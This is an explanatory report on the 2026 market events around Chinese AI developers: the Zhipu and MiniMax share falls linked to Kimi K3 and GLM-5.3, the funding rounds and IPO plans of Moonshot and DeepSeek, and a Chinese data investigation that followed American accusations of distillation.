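In the same circular, MiniMax asked shareholders for permission to issue up to another 69.8 million shares, because the July sales had used or reserved 88% of the existing allowance. It said this would give it flexibility until the next annual meeting. Both the company and the investors whose lock-ups were due to end in October might therefore bring more shares to the market.

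### 17 July and Kimi K3

Both share prices had been falling for several days when Kimi K3 came out on Friday 17 July. The 16 July prices below are calculated from the next day's percentage changes.

| Price in HK$ | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 8 July | 1,825 | About 370 |
| 9 July | 1,888 at 2:19 p.m. | 297.40 at the close |
| Placing price | 1,588 | 268 |
| Close on 16 July | 1,548 | 256 |
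| Close on 17 July | 1,107 | 216 |

Zhipu fell 28.49% on the 17th and MiniMax fell 15.62%, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). The falls cut Zhipu's market value by about HK$205 billion, to HK$515.4 billion, and left MiniMax worth HK$75.4 billion. TechWeb linked them to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had topped Arena's front-end coding ranking.

The timing supports that explanation, since no lock-up ended on 17 July and buyers had already held the shares from both placings for several days. The relative size of the falls supports it too. If new supply had been the main cause, MiniMax should have fallen more than Zhipu, because its float had grown much more. Zhipu had more to lose from a strong rival in coding, because GLM-5.2's success with programmers had driven its shares up in June.

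Zhipu's closing price of HK$1,107 was within 1% of its close on 12 June, the last before the American access cut-off and the release of GLM-5.2. The shares had lost the gains they had made since then. Investors appear to have valued Zhipu as the best available alternative to American models, and then to have decided that it could easily lose that position. MiniMax, which had never held that position, was 45% below its 12 June close.

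Supply could still have made the fall worse. Before July, the cornerstone investors could not sell, and the buyers in the placing did not yet own their shares. By 17 July the two groups together had 45 million Zhipu shares. The placing buyers were already losing money on 16 July, and a day later they were down 30%, or HK$9.5 billion. Some may have sold to limit their losses.

On the other hand, Zhipu's larger float should have made its price less volatile. When Zhipu fell 22.8% in one day in February, only about 17 million shares were free to trade. A 28% fall with about 63 million tradable shares probably took much more selling, or a much more widespread change of opinion. Kimi K3 is therefore the most likely trigger, but prices alone cannot show how far it would have made Zhipu fall if the cornerstone and placing shares had still been off the market.

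Zhipu's timing was fortunate. If it had sold the same number of shares at the same percentage discount after 17 July, it would have raised about HK$19 billion, roughly HK$12 billion less than it did.

### 18 August and GLM-5.3

Zhipu's shares recovered part of the loss over the following weeks. On 14 August, the day Zhipu released GLM-5.3, short sellers sold its shares at an average price of about HK$1,310, calculated from the volume and value given by 新浪财富汇. On Tuesday 18 August the shares fell more than 16% at one point, to below HK$1,000, and closed 13.3% lower. These figures imply a close of about HK$1,200 on the 17th and HK$1,040 on the 18th. MiniMax fell more than 13% at one point on the 18th and lost everything it had regained since late July.

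新浪财富汇 reports further falls of 16.63% for Zhipu and 12.22% for MiniMax by midday on 19 August, but these figures are almost certainly from the 18th, because the article appeared at 9:53 on the morning of the 19th. There is no good evidence of a second crash on the 19th.

The article also reports that the two companies had lost about HK$900 billion of market value since their peaks. For Zhipu, this figure uses the closing price on 7 July, before the placing and Kimi K3. By 17 July the combined loss was about HK$1.15 trillion. That total adds losses measured from peaks three months apart, so no investor who owned both companies saw a loss that large from any single date.

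Analysts at the securities firm Daiwa said GLM-5.3 disappointed investors because they had been waiting for a larger flagship model. GLM-5.3 had the same 753 billion parameters as GLM-5.2 and owed its improvement mainly to further training. Daiwa also noted that GLM-5.2 cost more than twice as much to use as DeepSeek's V4 Pro at off-peak prices, which made it harder for Zhipu to keep charging more. Goldman Sachs called GLM-5.3 another major leap for Chinese AI but kept a neutral rating on Zhipu's shares.

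The release of GLM-5.3 matches the timing of the August fall less closely than Kimi K3's release matched July's. Two trading days passed between the release and the close on 18 August. By the close on the 17th, Zhipu had apparently already fallen about 8% from its average short-sale price on the 14th, which may have been an early response to the model. But GLM-5.3 doesn't obviously explain why MiniMax fell almost as far as Zhipu on the 18th. If anything, a disappointing model from Zhipu should have been mildly good news for a competitor.

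A wider retreat from AI shares would explain why both fell. Nasdaq 100 and S&P 500 futures dropped during Asian trading hours that day. The Hang Seng Index rose 0.07% and the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 0.9%, so a general fall in Hong Kong share prices cannot account for losses of 13%. But shares in two other Hong Kong technology companies, 迈富时 (Marketingforce) and 国富量子 (GoFintech Quantum), fell almost 16%, and neither company was involved in Zhipu's model release or lock-up. Investors seem to have sold a particular group of risky technology shares.

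Beforehand, on 14 August, short sellers sold 885,200 Zhipu shares, the most since 9 July, and 1.55 million MiniMax shares. Short sales of MiniMax had exceeded a million shares a day since 6 August, more than a week before GLM-5.3 was released, so the model cannot have prompted all of them. The lock-ups that ended in July may have made short selling easier by letting more shareholders lend their shares. If so, the additional supply contributed to the August fall even though no large lock-up ended that month.

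Zhipu and MiniMax fell by similar amounts on 18 August, which suggests that a shared cause mattered more that day than on 17 July, when Zhipu fell nearly twice as far as MiniMax. It is much harder to tell which shared cause mattered, because American futures were weak, short positions were heavy and more shares were available to trade, all at the same time. GLM-5.3 may also have added to Zhipu's loss. MiniMax's failure to hold its rebound does not show how much the added supply of shares mattered, because investors still expected about 39 million more shares in October and had reason to sell before then.

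## July to October 2026: Moonshot prepares its Hong Kong offering

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO at the start of September 2026, according to press reports citing unnamed people. Eight months earlier its founder, Yang Zhilin, had told staff that the company was in no rush to list. In the meantime, Moonshot's valuation had risen from US$4.3 billion to US$35 billion, and its Kimi K3 model had attracted more customers than its computers could serve.

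### The funding rounds

The table covers the rounds from May onwards and relies on press reports, not company disclosures. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives the amount and investors for May. 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, which carries a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, gives the May valuation. The July figures come from Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

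| 2026 | Amount raised | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Over US$2 billion | Meituan, China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE | Over US$20 billion |
| July | US$3.5 billion | Not named | US$35 billion, including the new money |
| August to October | Undisclosed | Not named | About US$50 billion, before the new money |

Reports gave three different valuations for the July round. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, gives US$30 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, gives US$31.5 billion. Bloomberg reported US$35 billion a week later. The two higher figures are consistent if Moonshot was worth US$31.5 billion before the round and raised US$3.5 billion, which would give the new investors 10% of the company. The US$30 billion figure is probably the starting valuation, since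 Moonshot opened the round at that level in early June, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026).

The release of Kimi K3 on 17 July probably explains why Moonshot raised US$3.5 billion after first seeking US$1 billion to US$2 billion, and why it could ask for a valuation of US$50 billion only weeks later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported on 5 August that, according to one person familiar with the later round, investors became keener after the release. Most of the rise in valuation from US$4.3 billion came before the release, so K3 can't explain it.

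It is less clear when that round finished. According to a report relayed in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026), Moonshot told investors the round would close on 27 August. On 2 September, however, LatePost described it as still under way, and on 19 October the Thai news site Posttoday (2026) described it as closed. The October reports put Moonshot's value at US$50 billion without saying whether that includes the new money. If it doesn't, the company's value after the round was higher by the amount raised.

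### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns during training. It was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it, according to Bloomberg. It can process a million tokens at once, enough for a very long document or a large body of code. Moonshot had released K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, so K3 continued a pace of one major release a quarter.

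Moonshot said that K3 was better overall than every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 on some difficult tests, a first for a Chinese open-weight model. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on several benchmarks. This is consistent with Moonshot's claim, since a model can lead on some benchmarks and still rank third overall.

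Moonshot priced K3 about the same as Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced line. That was well below the price of the best American models but more than other Chinese developers charged. MiniMax had tried to double its price in June and given up within about a week, so K3's sales were a useful test of whether customers would pay more for a better Chinese model.

Demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity. On the evening of 19 July, two days after the model's release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers and kept its capacity for existing ones, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. An ordinary software company can add a customer at almost no cost, but K3 uses computing time for every answer. Rapid growth therefore increases a model developer's need for money, at least at first. This helps explain why Moonshot kept raising money after taking in more than US$5.5 billion between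 May and July.

Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model in October, with stronger coding, financial research and 3D design (孙, 2026, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*). The company deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Frequent upgrades matter to investors because a lead in this market can be very short. Zhipu had led Chinese coding models for about five weeks when K3 came out.

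### Earning money from a model anyone can download

Moonshot published K3's weights, the model's parameters, on 27 July. Anyone can now run K3 without going through Moonshot, but few people have the equipment. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so running the model well requires a large group of expensive AI chips. Most users find it easier to pay someone who already has them.

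Moonshot sells subscriptions to its chatbot at several prices, access to its models for businesses, and an AI agent called Kimi Work. But other companies can download its K3 model and sell access to it too. They have no training costs to recover, and a company with cheaper chips or electricity can charge less than Moonshot does.

The K3 licence requires any company that hosts the model commercially and takes in more than US$20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). The same article cites an August Reuters report that Moonshot was discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Smaller hosts need no such agreement, which helps the model spread and costs Moonshot relatively little.

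If a cloud company sold US$100 million of K3 use in a year and paid Moonshot 30%, Moonshot would receive US$30 million and have almost no computing costs. Zhipu's cloud business had a gross margin of 18.9% in 2025. At that margin, Moonshot would have to sell about US$159 million of access through its own service to make the same gross profit. The cloud company would also supply the chips, which Moonshot was short of in July.

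Sales of K3 under these agreements could therefore be much more profitable than sales from Moonshot's own computers. The agreements could also draw customers from Moonshot's own service, because many businesses already buy computing from the three American companies and would find it convenient to use K3 there. That trade-off would be good for Moonshot while it has to turn customers away, but worse if it later has spare capacity.

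The talks were at an early stage, and politics could end them. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and repeated an allegation of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. American cloud companies may hesitate to pay a developer that their government accuses of copying American models.

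### Annual recurring revenue

Press reports give Moonshot's ARR at four dates in 2026, and a target for the end of the year.

| 2026 | ARR | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Over US$100 million | LatePost |
| April | US$200 million | Bloomberg |
| June | US$300 million | Bloomberg |
| August | Over US$1 billion | Bloomberg, citing people who described what Moonshot told investors |
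| End of year (target) | US$2 billion | Bloomberg |

ARR more than tripled between June and August, and K3 is the obvious cause. The only evidence from a named person at the company is a social media post by Zhang Yutong, Kimi's president, on 18 July, when K3 had been out for one day. Zhang wrote that ARR from business customers had multiplied since the release and had just had its largest one-day increase. A day or two of launch sales, scaled up to a year, is a poor guide to what customers will spend over that year.

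One person told Bloomberg in late July that daily sales had risen at least sixfold since K3's launch. Six times June's ARR would be US$1.8 billion, but Moonshot reportedly told investors only that ARR had passed US$1 billion in August. Some of the launch demand may have faded, or the pause on new subscriptions may have held sales back. Daily sales may also have included annual subscriptions, which customers pay for upfront but which should add only one year's price to ARR.

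LatePost notes that companies use ARR to mean two things. "Annual recurring revenue" traditionally covers subscriptions, which are fairly stable from month to month. "Annual run rate" is all recent income, including one-off projects, scaled up to a year. Zhipu and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean, and it is also unclear from the reports on Moonshot. The distinction matters more for Moonshot than it would for a business software company, because developers who pay by use can switch to another model the following month.

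Moonshot's revenue will look much smaller than its ARR. If the figures in the table are run rates, the company can't have taken in much more than US$100 million in the first half of 2026. Even if ARR rose steadily from US$1 billion in August to US$2 billion in December, revenue for the whole year would be only about US$750 million. Zhipu has a similar gap. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan (about US$142 million), while it reported ARR of US$1.6 billion for August.

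Still, the August figure changed Moonshot's standing among the three companies. In July Bloomberg described its business as smaller than Zhipu's, which was on track for US$1 billion of annual sales. In August Moonshot's ARR was apparently about two thirds of Zhipu's and above MiniMax's, which had passed US$800 million.

### From the shareholder resolution to the filing

Moonshot began considering a Hong Kong listing earlier in 2026 and held talks with CICC and Goldman Sachs. The table lists the reported steps since July and the source for each.

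| When | Step | Confirmed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| July | Moonshot asks its investors to approve a Hong Kong listing | Reported, unnamed people |
| By July | It starts to dismantle its offshore structure | Reported |
| 3 August | It denies a report that it will file that month and raise about US$3 billion | Confirmed, company statement |
| About 1 September | It files confidentially with the Hong Kong exchange | Reported; the company declined to comment |
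| Early September | CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs are the sponsors, and Bank of America joins as overall coordinator | Reported, unnamed people |
| 3 and 4 September | It plans to raise US$3 billion, then up to US$5 billion | Reported, unnamed people |
| October | It aims to list in the first quarter of 2027 | Reported |

Moonshot had raised US dollars from foreign investors through an offshore entity, which complicated its plan to list in Hong Kong. Since March, China's securities regulator had been pressing companies with offshore structures to move onshore before listing there. The Financial Times reported in August that Moonshot was changing its structure and bringing in several large state-backed investors, in the hope of winning official approval. State-owned China Mobile had already taken part in its May round.

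Osawa described the overhaul as complete by the time Moonshot filed. Caixin estimated that the process takes six to twelve months, and Bloomberg reported in mid-July only that Moonshot had begun, so finishing before the filing would have been quick. Moonshot may have started in the spring, when the regulator's pressure became public, or filed before finishing the work. The prospectus should settle this, because it has to describe how the company reached its present ownership.

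The move also subjects Moonshot's backers to the 12-month lock-up that applies to mainland companies. If Moonshot lists in March 2027, investors who bought at a valuation of US$50 billion could not sell until March 2028. New buyers would not face a release of locked-up shares after six months, as MiniMax's did, but the free float would stay small for the first year, and the price could be as volatile as Zhipu's was in the spring.

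In August, Moonshot told the news outlet Jiemian that a report of a filing that month was untrue, according to 东方财富网's *月之暗面回应港股IPO传闻* (2026). On Wednesday 2 September, LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed "this week", which means 31 August at the earliest. The report Moonshot had denied was therefore wrong by a few days at most, and its figure of US$3 billion reappeared in September. When asked about the filing, Moonshot did not deny it, but said it had no comment on market rumours and nothing to disclose for the time being, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026).

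### Proceeds, banks and timetable

The reported size of the offer rose from US$3 billion to as much as US$5 billion in a single day. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, cautions against treating US$5 billion as settled, because people close to the deal were still giving out new figures. The figures may differ only because the reporters spoke to different people.

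A US$5 billion offering would raise more than four times as much as Zhipu and MiniMax together raised in their main January offers, and a US$3 billion offering more than twice as much. If Moonshot were worth US$50 billion before the sale, new shareholders would own 9.1% of it after a US$5 billion offering, close to the proportions that Zhipu and MiniMax sold, or 5.7% after a US$3 billion offering.

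Constantin argues that American export controls restricted chips but not capital, so Western banks can now help finance a company the controls were meant to slow down. Three of the four reported banks are American or German, so the point about banks is fair. But the US also limits investment in Chinese technology, and Zhipu had to comply with those limits in its January offer. Moonshot's banks may be able to run the sale but not to offer the shares to some of their largest American clients.

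The expected listing date has moved back slightly. In July, Bloomberg's sources thought Moonshot could list within six months, or by mid-January 2027. In August, two people told the Financial Times that Moonshot might have to wait until 2027 to list, while a third thought it could list sooner if it resolved its regulatory problems. On 4 September, Bloomberg still reported that Moonshot might list before the end of the year. By early October, the target was the first quarter of 2027, according to البيان's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report in Arabic.

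*Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same target and adds that Moonshot could begin sounding out investors in October. These talks help the banks judge demand before they propose a price. Kitson also warns that an official data security investigation involving Moonshot and DeepSeek could change the offering's date and size.

### The steps that remain

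Kitson's account describes none of the following steps as complete:

1. The China Securities Regulatory Commission clears the Hong Kong listing.
2. The Hong Kong exchange finishes its review, and its Listing Committee holds a hearing.
3. Moonshot publishes a nearly final prospectus.
4. It signs up cornerstone investors and opens the offer.
5. The banks set the final price and allot the shares, and trading begins.

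The prospectus will show Moonshot's audited revenue, gross margin and spending on computing, which the press reports don't give. Its accounts would include about two and a half months of K3 sales if they ran to September 2026, but none if they ended in June. For comparison, the accounts in Zhipu's January offer ended six months before trading began, and those in MiniMax's ended three months before.

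The January listings also offer a rough check on the timetable. Zhipu applied to the securities regulator for clearance on 3 July 2025 and started trading 189 days later. If Moonshot applied to the regulator when it filed in Hong Kong and took equally long, it would start trading around 10 March 2027. MiniMax took about seven months from its first application, a pace that would have Moonshot trading in early April. A first-quarter listing is therefore possible, but if Moonshot took over three weeks longer than Zhipu, it would list in the second quarter.

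## June to October 2026: DeepSeek raises outside money and prepares to list in Shanghai

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan in June and about 105 billion yuan in a second round, which closed in the autumn and valued the company at just over 600 billion yuan (about US$90 billion). The investment bank CITIC Securities has been preparing it for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market since September, according to press reports citing unnamed people.

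### Why the founder's money was no longer enough

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, could easily pay for a small research lab. It managed about 70 billion yuan in 2025 and made roughly 39.6 billion yuan for its clients, according to Top华人科创社's *上市在即，高瓴创投90后合伙人或将出任DeepSeek CFO* (2026). If High-Flyer kept a fifth of the gains, as hedge funds commonly do, it would have earned 8 to 10 billion yuan. But DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, nearly ten times as much as a year earlier, according to 投资界's *梁文锋招到CFO* (2026).

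Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with 160,000 Huawei chips, at a total cost of tens of billions of yuan. In *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, Li (2026) gives computing costs as the reason DeepSeek dropped its long resistance to outside capital.

DeepSeek was also losing researchers. Its staff held options, or rights to buy shares at a set price, but without outside investors nobody could tell what the shares were worth. This became more awkward as Zhipu's share price rose. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli, a main contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, left for Xiaomi, and that Guo Daya, who worked on its R1 reasoning model, left for ByteDance and a package reportedly worth nearly 100 million yuan. DeepSeek had only about 300 employees, so it could not lose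 many researchers this senior.

A funding round gives the options a price, but employees still need buyers for their shares, which a stock exchange listing would provide. Liang reportedly also hopes to use money from an IPO to pay for better incentives.

### The June round

Liang personally put in about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in June. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates invested about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the venture firms Monolith and IDG Capital invested about 3 billion each. Two smaller firms invested 1.5 billion each, and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund invested just under 1 billion.

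The outside investors, except for the national fund, bought into a partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership owns the DeepSeek shares. These investors have no votes in DeepSeek, but they can see its financial information before others and have priority in later funding rounds.

DeepSeek's valuation had risen during the talks from about US$10 billion in April to over US$20 billion within days and nearly US$45 billion in May, according to *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Reports of the final valuation range from about 330 billion to nearly 400 billion yuan, including the new money.

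According to company records, the June partnership owned 8.5% of DeepSeek just before the second round. Its investors had paid about 30 billion yuan for that stake, which valued the whole company at about 352 billion yuan (US$52 billion) including the new money and about 301 billion yuan (US$44 billion) without it. The valuations of US$45 billion in May and more than US$50 billion in June may therefore be the same price before and after adding the money raised.

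### The second round

DeepSeek began talking to new investors within weeks. In July, it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion before the investment. It soon raised the target to 50 billion yuan, and by early October to between 80 and 100 billion, with Tencent and CATL leading the round, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026).

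The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that the round was complete at US$15 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Global Times reported the same day, in *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), that the round had not yet closed but was expected to in the coming days. The new investors had appeared in company records by 19 November, so the round had closed by then.

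| 2026 | New money | Valuation | Does the valuation include the new money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, first round | 51 billion yuan | About 352 billion yuan | Yes |
| July, talks | At least 10 billion yuan | At least 480 billion yuan | No |
| September, talks | 50 billion yuan | 500 billion yuan | No |
| October and November, second round | About 105.5 billion yuan | About 605.5 billion yuan | Yes |

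The last row is calculated from DeepSeek's registered capital, which grows in proportion to the shares it issues and rose by 21.1%. If the company was worth 500 billion yuan beforehand, the new shares cost 105.5 billion. According to 东方财富网's *千亿融资落定！DeepSeek完成工商变更* (2026), people involved in the deal gave the same figure as the top of their range for the round, but put DeepSeek's value afterwards at 615.5 billion yuan. That is probably 10 billion too high, since 500 billion plus 105.5 billion is 605.5 billion.

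A second partnership holds the shares of the 31 new investors. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, gives each investor's percentage and reports that Monolith's fund invested 7.5 billion yuan. These figures imply that Tencent and CATL invested about 10 billion each, and China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities about 8 billion each. CITIC therefore has a stake in the company it is preparing to list, which gives it a direct interest in a high price. Monolith's fund raised money from 13 listed companies, including the chip designer MetaX and the bubble tea chain Mixue.

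DeepSeek had unusual power over its investors. It vetted the people behind each fund and rejected at least one person whom several funds had wanted as a client. Some investors asked for better terms and were told there was nothing to negotiate. They also received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining the partnership, and others held back after calculating their likely after-tax returns.

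### DeepSeek's revenue

DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to 投资界, with a gross margin of 44.6%. API access to its models had a gross margin of 82.9%, compared with 18.9% for Zhipu's cloud business in 2025. The API margin is surprisingly high for a company known for low prices and suggests that DeepSeek's models are very cheap to run, although it depends on which computing costs the company counts against API sales.

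The net loss for the seven months was 715 million yuan, against 935 million in the whole of 2025, so the average monthly loss rose by about 30%. 投资界's summary describes the lower total as a clear improvement, but that compares seven months with twelve.

The loss is small compared with the 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending, probably because companies spread the cost of equipment in their accounts over the years they use it. If the equipment lasts five years, it will add about 2.2 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs, so its losses are likely to grow unless revenue rises several times over.

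At its average rate for January to July, DeepSeek would take in about 814 million yuan (US$120 million) a year. Its valuation after the second round was about 740 times that. The Information, in a July report that Dina cites, put annualised revenue much higher, near US$500 million, which would lower the multiple to about 180. Both revenue figures could be right if sales grew very fast just before July, but they could also measure different things. DeepSeek will have to report audited revenue in its prospectus.

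### Preparations for the listing

According to 字母榜, DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks in July and aimed to have its accounts ready by the end of December. It expected to apply in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when the accounts were finished, and to list in 2027.

Reports emerged on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities. CITIC was already examining the business but had not signed an agreement for pre-listing tutoring, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026).

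DeepSeek also needed a chief financial officer, a job it had first advertised in February 2025. Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to hire Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture firm GL Ventures, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). Yan had formally joined by 23 September, according to 财经网's *严文韬入职DeepSeek任CFO* (2026).

Yan had worked on investments in both Zhipu and MiniMax but had never run a company's finances. 字母榜 pointed out that DeepSeek's advertisement had asked for expertise in accounting standards, tax and compliance. Yan's experience was better suited to closing the funding round and explaining the company to investors, so others will probably have to do much of the accounting work for the prospectus.

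The Wall Street Journal's sources expected a listing early in 2027, which looks optimistic. Zhipu was still not trading in Shanghai nine months after it registered for tutoring, and on 19 November Yang said DeepSeek was still planning to start its formal process later in the year. Even if DeepSeek moved much faster than Zhipu, it would have to pass reviews by the exchange and the regulator. A listing in the middle of 2027 or later is more likely, and an official data investigation could delay it further.

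### Why Shanghai

DeepSeek has not publicly explained why it chose Shanghai, but one reason may be that its existing shareholders could trade their shares more easily there. China Mobile, China Telecom and a fund linked to the state insurer China Life provided about 16 billion yuan of the second round. The national AI fund appears to have added about 1 billion directly. If DeepSeek listed only in Hong Kong, existing shareholders would need another regulatory filing before trading their shares there, as Zhipu's do. In Shanghai, they can trade once their lock-ups end.

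State investors provided only 2% of the money in June, so the desire to please them is easy to overstate. 字母榜 suggested in July that DeepSeek wanted the second round partly to bring in more state funds. The state-linked share rose to about 16%, but private companies and funds still supplied most of the money.

DeepSeek's use of Chinese chips also suits a mainland listing. Besides buying from Huawei, it is reportedly designing its own AI chip, which 字母榜 estimates would cost about 3 billion yuan to develop for a Chinese production line. The memory chip designer GigaDevice and a fund linked to the chip maker SMIC invested in DeepSeek's second funding round. DeepSeek has also bought about 175 million yuan of shares in the memory maker CXMT's IPO and about 141 million yuan in the robot maker Unitree's, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026). Using Chinese chips would help less in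 Hong Kong, where foreign funds might worry that DeepSeek's chips are weaker than those of its American rivals.

The June guideline opened the STAR Market's fifth listing standard, which has no profit or revenue test, to model developers. Like Zhipu, DeepSeek may not need it, because by July 2026 its revenue for the year had passed the 300 million yuan that the fourth standard requires. The guideline still helps by showing that Beijing wants such companies to list.

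Listing in Hong Kong would have given DeepSeek access to foreign investors and let it sell more shares quickly, as Zhipu did in its July placing. Both matter less to a company that has just raised 105 billion yuan in China. American investors might have been unable to buy DeepSeek's shares anyway, as they were in Zhipu's IPO.

### Research and the duties of a listed company

DeepSeek's managers told potential investors in July that the company would stay focused on frontier research and not turn to short-term commercial products. Liang, the founder, has enough control to keep that promise. Securities Times estimated that Liang owned about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, after the second round. Liang also runs the first-round partnership and controls the manager of the second, so outside investors cannot outvote the founder even if they vote together. If DeepSeek sold 10% of its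 shares in an IPO, Liang would still own about 60%.

Many of the industrial companies among DeepSeek's current investors wanted to use its technology or work with it, and many investors cited support for Chinese models as one of their reasons for investing, according to 杨. Such shareholders may accept years of losses more readily than a venture fund would.

At DeepSeek's infrastructure spending rate for January to July, the second round alone would last more than five years, so the company doesn't need to chase sales to survive. But an analyst cited by Global Times expected leading Chinese models to grow to between 5 and 8 trillion parameters in 2027, with computing costs perhaps rising several times over. If DeepSeek's spending rose fivefold, the same money would last about 13 months. The company would then have to raise more, on terms that depended on what investors thought of its business.

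A listing would also end much of DeepSeek's secrecy. Its private investors accepted very little information, but a listed DeepSeek would have to publish regular accounts, which would show competitors how much it spends and earns, and promptly disclose important events to all shareholders. The Shanghai guideline also calls for a definite plan to make money, which would be hard for DeepSeek to write because it has told investors it will put research first.

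Liang could ignore a fall in DeepSeek's share price like Zhipu's on the day Kimi K3 came out, but employees whose options had lost much of their value might not. The listing is partly meant to keep researchers, but a long decline could lead them to start leaving again. Managers might respond by releasing models earlier or choosing projects with quicker returns.

Liang's control makes a forced change of strategy very unlikely. Pressure is more likely to come from staff and the need for more money, and it would probably build over several years. Buyers in the IPO would be paying for research whose direction they could not influence, and they would have little recourse if it never became profitable.

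### DeepSeek's route compared with Moonshot's

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | STAR Market, Shanghai | Hong Kong |
| Investors who can buy | Chiefly mainland investors; individuals must meet wealth and experience tests | Investors from almost anywhere, though US rules may exclude some Americans |
| Stage reached | Bank hired and examining the business; no application reported by 19 November | Confidential application reported in early September |
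| Expected listing | 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |

Moonshot is further ahead, even though it had to move its ownership onshore first. DeepSeek's main company is in Hangzhou and its new investors hold their shares through mainland partnerships, so it doesn't need a comparable restructuring. It mostly still has to prepare audited accounts and pass the mainland reviews.

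## September 2026: the data investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, began investigating whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had let sensitive customer data reach the American company Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites unnamed people. The article appeared on 22 September, three weeks after Moonshot's reported filing in Hong Kong and two weeks after reports that DeepSeek had hired a bank. The case grew out of American complaints that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, but the CAC is concerned about the customer data.

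### The American accusations up to 8 September

Distillation is a normal technique when a developer owns both models, but American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI firms of mass data harvesting*. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* gives over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

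On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024, and that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025. They also disputed the US$5.6 million training cost that had helped make DeepSeek famous, because it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

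The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that the government had directed them. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the passage on government awareness.

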